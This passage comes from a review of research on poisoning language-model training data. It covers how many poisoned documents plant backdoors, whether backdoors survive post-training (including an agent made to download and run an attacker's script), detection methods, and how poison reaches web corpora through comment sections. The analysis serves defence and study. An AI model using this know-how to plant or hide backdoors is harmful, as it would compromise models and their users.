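To restore the 96% chance in a corpus of a billion documents, the attacker would need 25,000 poisoned documents, a hundred times as many as before. Under the same formula, then, the number of poisoned documents matters for unique triggers, while their share matters for ordinary contexts. That share is measured among documents with the same context, not across the whole corpus.

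Under the counting model, belief manipulation should depend on the share. Honest pages about a drug or a printer become more numerous as the corpus grows, so the attacker would have to write more to keep up. The same should apply to a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary situation, such as a common type of file on the victim's computer. An attacker who chooses such a trigger so that victims will set it off themselves may need more poison.

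Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama fits the counting model. They matched every poisoned example with one refusal of a harmful request, so when they enlarged the dataset, nearly all the added examples were harmless conversations, which don't teach the model how to answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed, as expected if unrelated text doesn't compete with them. But a direct test of the explanation would plant the same behaviour behind triggers that appear more or less often in clean text, and none of the studies described so far did this.

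The counting model wrongly predicts that 100 poisoned documents, or even one, would be enough with a unique trigger. In the experiments, 100 documents failed. The formula gives the probability the language model would reach if training continued until the error stopped falling, and doesn't account for how many steps that would take. It is plausible that both explanations apply, with competing text determining what the model would eventually learn and the number of training steps containing poisoned documents determining how much of that it learns.

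The formula also doesn't account for forgetting. Pythia's backdoor faded during training on clean text, although that text presumably never contained the trigger. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched their inserted texts, so there should have been almost no other copies in either corpus, yet the larger corpus still weakened memorisation. Forgetting probably happens because a model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so learning from one text can disturb what it learned from another.

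Such interference is probably weaker for a strange trigger than for a passage of ordinary phrases. This is consistent with the results for Pythia, where clean training removed the response to near-triggers much faster than the response to the real trigger.

### How damage to ordinary text depends on the share

The share of poisoned data can still matter for other effects. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examine how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on filtered web text, to which they added either gibberish or passages that switch language. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

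Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

One would expect Δ to grow with the square of the poison rate ε, at least when ε is small. A fully trained clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where any small change to its parameters makes its predictions slightly worse. Take a single parameter θ, measured from its best clean value, and let the clean loss be ½hθ², where h is the steepness of the valley. If the poison pulls on the parameter with strength g, the combined loss for small ε is roughly:

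½hθ² + εgθ

This is lowest at θ = −εg ÷ h, so the parameter moves in proportion to ε. Putting that value back into the clean loss gives the damage:

damage = ε²g² ÷ 2h

Doubling the poison rate should therefore make the damage four times as large. Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that is smooth in a strict mathematical sense and has a well-defined minimum. Only whole-number powers of ε can appear in the formula for the damage, and the first power drops out because the slope at the minimum is zero.

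Their models did not follow this rule. The damage was roughly Cεᵃ, where the exponent a was generally not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Stopping training before a model reaches the bottom of the valley can make the damage proportional to ε, but doesn't by itself produce a fractional exponent. At the end of training, both a and C were higher for larger models. That trend is hard to interpret because the largest model's listed training budget, 39.9 billion tokens, is about twice what the paper's formula gives.

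### A heavy-tailed explanation

To explain the fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues propose that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. They call such data heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose that training limits the influence of any example to some cutoff τ. A low cutoff loses useful information from rare clean examples, while a high one gives the poison more influence. The total error in what the model learns is then roughly:

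error = τ^(−β) + ε × τ^γ

Here β describes how quickly the loss of clean information shrinks as the cutoff rises, and γ how quickly the poison's influence grows. The two terms balance when τ is ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Because the damage grows with the square of the error, its exponent is:

a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

For example, if β is 3 and γ is 1, a is 1.5, and doubling the poison rate makes the damage about 2.8 times as large. When extreme examples are very rare, β is large and the exponent returns to 2.

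The researchers then exactly solved a simplified regression model in which each training example provides information about only one parameter. The exponent depends on q, which is lower when extreme values are more common. If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as the poison rate shrinks, the exponent is q ÷ (q + 2). If every parameter first gets an unlimited number of examples, it is 2 − 2 ÷ q. For q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. Simulations agreed with both formulas.

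The explanation resembles the argument about competition. When examples are scarce, most parameters receive no poisoned examples, but a single one can badly distort the parameter it reaches because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. When examples are plentiful, every parameter receives both clean and poisoned examples, and the poison's share determines the distortion. A rare trigger resembles the first case and a popular subject the second, although Halder and colleagues' model includes neither triggers nor subjects.

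The connection to real language models is less secure. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as the cutoff. Training quickly adjusts the parameters in directions where the loss changes steeply, but takes much longer in nearly flat directions. With more time, the model learns more from the clean data in the flat directions, but the effect of the poison also builds up there. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in one 168-million-parameter model after 3 billion tokens of training and found the heavy-tailed pattern their explanation requires. They acknowledge that several other assumptions still need experimental support, and that the law may change at very low poison rates.

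### A share law alongside a count threshold

The results of Halder et al. and Souly et al. are compatible because the two groups measured different behaviour. Clean perplexity is an average over ordinary text, almost none of which contains the trigger. A model can produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears without noticeably changing this average.

Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than earlier attack studies, in which the highest rate was 0.1%, used by Zhang and colleagues. Even at 0.1%, Halder and colleagues' smallest model would have trained on about 8.7 million poisoned tokens, about twenty times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Any threshold near 250 documents would therefore lie far below the range Halder and colleagues studied.

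If both results hold more widely, an attack with a fixed number of documents would become harder to notice in larger training runs. In Souly and colleagues' runs, 250 documents made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. If C stayed constant, the damage to ordinary text would be about 22 times smaller with an exponent of 1 and about 100 times smaller with an exponent of 1.5, while the backdoor would remain about equally strong. Halder and colleagues found a higher C in larger models, which would offset some of this reduction, and their law may not apply at shares this small.

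## Tests of whether poisoning survives post-training

Post-training can weaken a backdoor planted through web text, leave it unchanged, or make it usable for the first time.

### How post-training can weaken or reveal a backdoor

Post-training changes the same parameters that store the backdoor, so it can weaken the backdoor unintentionally. Further pretraining on clean text had a similar effect on the backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. The backdoor weakens more when the clean examples contradict the behavior the attacker planted. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared.

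A rare trigger protects a backdoor from most correction because clean SFT examples don't contain the trigger, and reinforcement learning can't penalise a behaviour that never appears during training. DPO and often reinforcement learning also discourage large changes from the starting model. Developers include this constraint to preserve the model's abilities, but it may also keep a backdoor in place.

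Post-training can also reveal a backdoor that was not apparent in the base model. The base model may have learned to associate a situation with a particular command without having learned how an agent issues commands. Once SFT teaches that format, the planted behaviour can appear. A low success rate right after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the poisoning failed.

### Early tests with backdoors planted by fine-tuning

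The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to have backdoors that made it write insecure code or answer with a hostile phrase, then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors more effectively than the other methods, and it worked best on smaller models.

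These models are now several generations old. The experiment also provides little evidence about web poisoning, because Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and could train the behaviour in as firmly as they liked. They showed that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant a lasting one through web pages.

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning don't always last either. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the SFT data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the attack succeeded in more than 90% of tests with the trigger. DPO on clean data then disabled the backdoor. Harmfulness scores from a separate model no longer distinguished answers with the trigger from answers without it.

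The small size of this model may explain part of the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. How the clean data relates to the backdoor may also matter. If the clean preferences favoured harmless answers, as safety data normally does, DPO trained the model directly against the behaviour the attacker wanted, even though the clean data did not contain the trigger.

### Turning a poisoned model into a command-line agent

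In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the most complete test so far of poison that enters only through pretraining. The team came from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, and several of its advisers had worked on the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues. The team asked whether poisoned web text could make a finished agent take a harmful action, which no earlier pretraining experiment had tested.

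The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model series. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, so the smallest received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25.

The post-training data contained no poison. SFT used about 144,000 examples covering terminal commands, general instructions and safety, and the models went through them five times. DPO then used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for solving 200 terminal tasks that a program could check. The resulting agents read a request and write a command for the computer to run.

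As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The attacker wants the agent to write a specific command whenever the trigger is present, one that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can replace the script after the agent's release, a single memorised command could serve many purposes.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger is a sequence of unusual characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary-string trigger is a file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee of that company could set off the backdoor just by mentioning a file on their own machine.

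They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are imitation conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Zhang and colleagues had used poison of this kind. Declarations state the behaviour as a fact, in ordinary prose about how some system works. They are based on earlier work in which documents that merely assert something led a model to treat it as true.

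### How often the finished agent wrote the command

The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and had it answer each request 32 times. In their main measure, the attacker succeeds on a request if any of the 32 answers contains the command. They explain that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Their appendix also gives the share of individual answers that contain the command. The table shows both measures for declarations at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

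| Trigger | Parameters | Any of 32 tries | Lowest and highest run | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 600 million | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
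| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

The results depend a good deal on which trigger is used to measure them. The largest agent wrote the command about half the time with the ordinary trigger, but less than once in fifty tries with the rare one.

The two measures together also show how the failures are spread. If the agent had the same chance p of writing the command on every request, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be:

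P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)³²

In the strongest of the three runs with the rare trigger at 4 billion parameters, a single try succeeded 4.0% of the time. If tries were independent, 32 of them would produce at least one success on 73% of requests, but the measured figure was 20%. The agent wrote the command in roughly one try out of five on those requests and never in 32 tries on the rest. An attacker who can wait for many users would gain from this, but repeating the same request would often achieve nothing.

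The results at each stage support the idea that SFT can reveal a backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the average success rate on the 32-try measure was 30.2% after pretraining, and individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After SFT, all three runs were above 80%. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the average by less than two percentage points. With the rare trigger, the average rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after SFT and ended at 10.5%.

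DPO probably had so little effect because its safety conversations didn't involve terminal commands. Reinforcement learning did involve commands, but it was a light version of that stage, with only 200 single-step tasks. Hu and colleagues also left out the training on selected high-quality text that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, and they say its effect on poison is unknown.

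In a sample of the planted commands, a language model classified 98.5% of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare one as able to download and run the script. The poison did no other visible harm to the models. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without it.

### Why declarations and ordinary triggers did better

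Demonstrations almost never worked. By the 32-try measure, they reached 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, while declarations reached 92.7% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like knowledge. Clean training can show a model how to use a terminal without correcting what it has learned about a certain kind of file. This explanation fits the rise in success after SFT, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

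The ordinary trigger also generalised to new file paths. After SFT, the largest agent responded 92.0% of the time to paths that had never appeared in the poison and 92.2% of the time to paths that had. It had evidently learned to respond to the company's name in a path, not just to the specific paths in the poison.

However, the researchers tested the two triggers with different kinds of requests. They tested the rare string on routine tasks, such as inspecting files and logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They tested the ordinary string on requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is natural. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

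Models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command. When the poisoned models received the routine tasks without the rare trigger, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers. But the reported controls don't include setup requests that mention another company's files, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depended on the company's name. If the agent also wrote the command for other setup requests, the backdoor would affect more people, and ordinary testing would be more likely to expose it.

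The ordinary trigger's success is probably only weak evidence against the argument that a common context needs more poison because clean text competes with it. File paths containing one particular company's name are probably scarce on the web, so this trigger may face almost as little competition as a strange string of characters. A path that appears on most computers would be a better test.

### The same amount of poison, with a much weaker result

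The 92.7% result came from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, at which the attacker contributes 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of average length. To find out how much less poison would be enough, Hu and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model once for each of several smaller amounts of declarations of the rare trigger.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
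|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest of these amounts is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens, in 250 documents, that Souly and colleagues used to plant the gibberish backdoor in their 2025 study. Yet the agent wrote the planted command for only 14 of 1,000 requests, and in about 22 of 32,000 answers.

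A backdoor that works this rarely could still matter to an attacker with thousands of victims. But it is much weaker than the 2025 result, and the evidence comes from one training run. Poisoning with 2,500 documents worked slightly better than with 50,000, which suggests that both figures are mostly noise around a very low rate.

The agent had to learn to write a particular command, which is harder than learning to produce gibberish, and it had also gone through post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested base models. Comparing the studies can't separate the effects of these two differences. Testing the agent before SFT doesn't help, because it had not yet learned the format in which it would write the command.

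The appendix reports further runs with only 250 documents, using the ordinary trigger on all three model sizes and the rare trigger on the two smaller ones. None of the finished agents wrote the command. These documents were about 200 tokens each, so together they contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. The runs show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor, though longer documents might have worked better.

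The most dangerous combination remains largely untested with small numbers of poisoned documents. For the ordinary trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried about 500,000 poisoned documents, which nearly always worked, and 250, which never worked. The number needed for this backdoor to start working could lie anywhere between the two.

Hu and colleagues say that the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues (2025) both show that planted behaviour survives SFT and DPO. This is true of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. But in the first version of their paper, Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training, and they describe their small simulation as evidence that the backdoor did not survive.

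### Product preferences that faded with size

In July 2026, three months before the agent study, Graf and colleagues published training experiments with a different aim and a nearly opposite result. They tried to make a model favour one company over a competitor without a trigger, using three pairs of rivals, one each from cars, aircraft and vaccines. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the attacker's chosen company, put 40 of them into the training data and kept 20 for testing.

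They pretrained models with 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They then applied SFT on clean chat and safety data, without DPO or reinforcement learning. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the favoured answer than to the same answer with the company names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

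The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The last column is the increase after SFT divided by the increase before it.

| Parameters | Increase in the base model | Increase after SFT | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
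| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Model size made almost no difference at this rate before SFT, but after SFT the two largest models had lost most of the planted preference. At the lowest rate, 0.001% of tokens, the effect was much weaker to begin with, and the smallest model kept about 60% of it after SFT while the largest kept about 20%.

More poison did not make the preference more persistent in the largest model. The increase measured after SFT was 2.3 points with 0.001% poison, 3.3 with 0.01% and 2.6 with 0.1%. Differences this small may be noise, since each score comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, and the published tables give no margins of error. The general decline in the effect with model size is clearer than any single figure for the larger models.

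Graf and colleagues also varied the poison's format. Some of it labelled the speakers as user and assistant, some labelled only the question and answer, and some had no labels. All three formats worked about equally well before SFT. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the labelled versions kept an increase of a little over two points after SFT, and the unlabelled version kept none. The agent study had found that declarations in plain prose lasted better than imitation conversations. But the two comparisons don't test quite the same thing, because those declarations state a general rule, while the unlabelled text still consisted of questions and answers.

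### Does size protect a model or expose it?

In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, larger models responded to the trigger more often. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are far larger than the ones they tested, to be at least as vulnerable. In the study of rival companies by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept less of the planted preference, which would suggest that frontier models are less vulnerable to propaganda. The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

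| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | One fixed command after a trigger | A preference between companies, with no trigger |
| Parameters | 600 million to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 100 million at every size | 2.6 million to 52 million |
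| Post-training | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | SFT |
| What counts as success | The command appears in at least one of 32 answers | The favoured answer is more probable |

Survival also means something different in the two studies. Graf and colleagues can measure what share of an effect remains, because a base model already shows the preference. The agent has no such baseline, only a final success rate. A larger agent might have lost a larger share of what it learned in pretraining and still succeeded more often because it had learned more.

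The difference in how the corpora grew probably doesn't explain the fading preferences, because the larger models in that study received up to twenty times as much poison as the smallest and still ended with less of its effect. Corpus growth could matter more for the agents. When Hu and colleagues trained each model on its own Chinchilla-optimal or near-optimal corpus, with 50,000 documents about the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% at 600 million parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These were single runs, so they don't establish a different trend, but they conflict with the paper's claim that success rises with size in every configuration.

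The planted behaviour and the post-training data seem to be the more important differences. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, where nothing contradicts it. A product preference has no trigger, so every clean example of how to answer a comparison question can weaken it. If larger models also learn more from those examples, greater size would strengthen both the poisoning and its correction.

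This account would also fit the backdoor that clean DPO disabled and the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors that persisted more in larger models, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. Researchers could test it by planting a triggered command and a product preference in the same series of models and giving them all the same post-training. Until someone does, neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what happens in a model a hundred times larger.

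### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Post-training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so developers would like to find them before release. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on this in a programme that began in 2020 and covered language models, image classifiers and other systems. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

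Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backward from a suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

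The programme also found that models develop weaknesses without being poisoned, for instance by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a weakness much as they would a planted one, so a defender who finds a strange input that changes a model's behaviour can't conclude that anybody poisoned the data. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an open problem because the number of possible inputs is so large and the triggers can be subtle.

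Newer methods rely on language models memorising some of their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner generates text from the suspect model, some of which may repeat the poison. It finds recurring strings in this text and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Among six models with a backdoor that produces insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

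The first step can fail if the model rarely generates text related to the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers generated 512 short texts from a model with a different backdoor, whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

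Poison from pretraining could be much harder to recover from a model's output than poison from fine-tuning. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If such a model produced text in exact proportion to its training data, a defender would have to generate about 600,000 documents to expect one poisoned example. Real models don't reproduce their training data so evenly, and a scanner can do better than generate at random, but poison usually makes up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set. An attacker might also leave nothing for the model to memorise. Souly and colleagues mention work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

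Weight analysis has improved for small models since the IARPA programme. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the model's parameters. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Both models are tiny, and their backdoors came from fine-tuning. An attacker can also defeat the method by training a model specifically to evade it.

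Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers trained on this activity could predict when a model with a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, even when their training examples did not reveal the trigger. Such a classifier could flag misbehavior while the model is in use, but it doesn't identify the trigger in advance.

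Most of this work concerns backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning. *Gaperon* (2025) offers a public test case for models with backdoors from pretraining. Its developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data of a series of French and English models for others to study. The triggers make the models switch from English to French or German. The 24-billion-parameter model switched in at least 99% of tests, and the 8-billion-parameter model in more than 98%.

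*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced one of these triggers through the 8-billion-parameter version. The trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's normal representation of which language it was using, so a defence that searched the middle of the model for early signs of French would have missed it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same kind of language switch in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing certain features stopped the switch, but the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the switch. In both studies the researchers already knew the trigger, unlike a developer who only suspects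 poisoning.

Hu and colleagues argue that for agents, it is more practical to check each action before it runs. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, limit what it may do, or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work without anyone finding the backdoor, even when the trigger is an ordinary file path that no filter could sensibly block. They don't protect against a planted product preference, which affects only what the model tells people.

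## What crawling and filtering let through, and what has been found in real corpora

Since developers can't reliably find a backdoor in a finished model, they have good reason to keep poison out of the training data. How hard that is depends on how much poison would get from the open web into the corpus, which the training experiments didn't measure. Graf and colleagues estimated this amount in the other half of their July 2026 study by tracing a stranger's comment from a web page to a training corpus.

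### From a comment section to the corpus

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl for comment sections and replaced the comments they found with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, but they set up private copies of the blogging software WordPress and confirmed that a comment posted there appeared in the page a crawler would save.

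| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying everything gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction puts it at 0.15%. The number of pages an attacker must try is then:

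pages to try = poisoned documents wanted ÷ P(included)

For 250 documents, this comes to roughly 190,000 pages.

The planted text has little effect on whether a page passes the filters. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% with the planted text, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters mostly remove pages that a developer would have discarded anyway.

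Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of the corpus, and an attacker would reach it only by commenting on every page that has comments. A 37.5-word comment is also much shorter than a typical encyclopaedia article.

### What the estimate leaves out

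The 190,000 attempts are on pages drawn at random from the crawl, about 97% of which have no comments. A real attacker would skip those pages. On a page that has comments, the chance of inclusion is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so 250 successes would take about 6,300 comments. The attack therefore looks much easier than it does when pages are chosen at random.

But a page that displays comments may not let strangers post new ones. An appendix to the study lists 372,883 pages with comment software, of which 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If the same share held for the main sample, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and an attacker drawing pages at random would need about 820,000. The appendix figures must come from a different sample, though, because they include twice as many pages with comments as the main text has pages in total. Both the 3.4% and the 23%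 are uncertain until the researchers explain the mismatch.

The estimate also leaves out spam controls. Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections in saved pages, which don't show whether a site blocks automated posts or a moderator deletes them. If these controls stopped 19 out of 20 comments, an attacker would need about 126,000 comments instead of 6,300. That rate is a guess, and measuring it would require posting on real sites, which the researchers ruled out because it could harm the sites and their users.

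The calculation also leaves out timing. It treats crawling as certain because Common Crawl had already saved every page in the sample. An attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment is posted and before anyone removes it.

Even if 250 comments got through, they might have no effect. Graf and colleagues take the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which used far longer documents. At 37.5 words each, 250 comments contain only about 9,400 words. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a command with 250 short documents and failed.

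Belief manipulation suits comments better, but its success may depend on the share of text that is poisoned. The lowest share that Graf and colleagues tested in training was 0.001% of tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model's corpus, that would be 55 million tokens, or about 1.1 million comments of 50 tokens each. If each comment had a 4% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post about 28 million. Posting comments looks plausible for an attack that needs a few hundred or a few thousand short documents, but much less plausible for one that needs a fixed share of a very large corpus.

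### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements almost always fails to get text into Common Crawl, though it seems an even easier way to put text on other people's pages. Anyone can buy ads through an automated exchange, and the site's owner rarely checks each one. But of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, about 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. The exchange fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs a script, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

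Some crawlers do run them, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. About three quarters of the slots then held an advertisement inside a separate frame, which browsers seal off from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all links suggested by Google or stray code, not text written by advertisers. The test did not cover sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner places directly.

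### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Simulations can only estimate what would get in, but auditors have also searched real crawls for text from known influence operations. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), focuses on the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish propaganda in enormous quantities. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language pages from the network, up from 37 a year earlier.

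This shows that the pages are in a crawl, but not that they passed any developer's filters, that they changed a model, or that the network's operators intended them to.

DFRLab looked for traces in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued the article word for word. DFRLab could learn almost nothing about the Pravda network this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's content is newer. DFRLab therefore tried an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It also tried older material from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, and Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names.

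| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT article, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Nearly word for word |
| A Doppelgänger news site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages without article text | No match |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Nearly word for word in at least one case |

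Like the advertisements, the Glassbridge articles were missing because their text loads only when a browser runs a script. The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, although the model may have learned it from copies on other sites. DFRLab takes the failure with Doppelgänger to show that archiving does not guarantee use in training. That failure is weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models reproduce only a small part of what they train on, mainly text they have seen many times.

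None of these tests measured whether the model had become more favourable to Russia. A model can reproduce an article and still describe its claims as false. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence.

The evidence of intent is also thin. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models, and notes that the site gives crawlers a complete list of its pages. Ordinary news sites also do this to appear in search engines. The network may well be aimed at AI systems, but the page counts would look the same if it were aimed at Google's search results.

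Many assistants also search the web while they answer, and earlier investigations by DFRLab and others found Russian propaganda reaching users through these searches. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has found it in a search, so the citation is not evidence about the model's training data. A developer can block a domain from live search immediately, but may have to retrain a model to remove the domain's influence from it.

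A much larger count of the same network deserves less weight. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains he associated with it, and reported nearly two million documents from 2024 alone. But his series begins in 2013, with 880,000 documents by 2020, whereas DFRLab dates the build-up of the English site from 2023. Two thirds of his documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both languages have long-established news outlets called Pravda, so he probably counted ordinary journalism. He estimated that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda.

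Brandizzi also checked Nemotron, a filtered training set from NVIDIA. He found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. He reads this as a failure of filtering, but if many of the matches were ordinary newspapers, a working quality filter should produce this difference. Even if they were all propaganda, a filter that selects for well-written prose isn't designed to reject well-written propaganda.

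### State media and its effect on answers

Research on Chinese state media goes further by connecting text in a training set to a change in a model. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from web crawls. They compared five-word sequences in each document with those in articles scripted by the Chinese state and articles from an official Communist Party study app.

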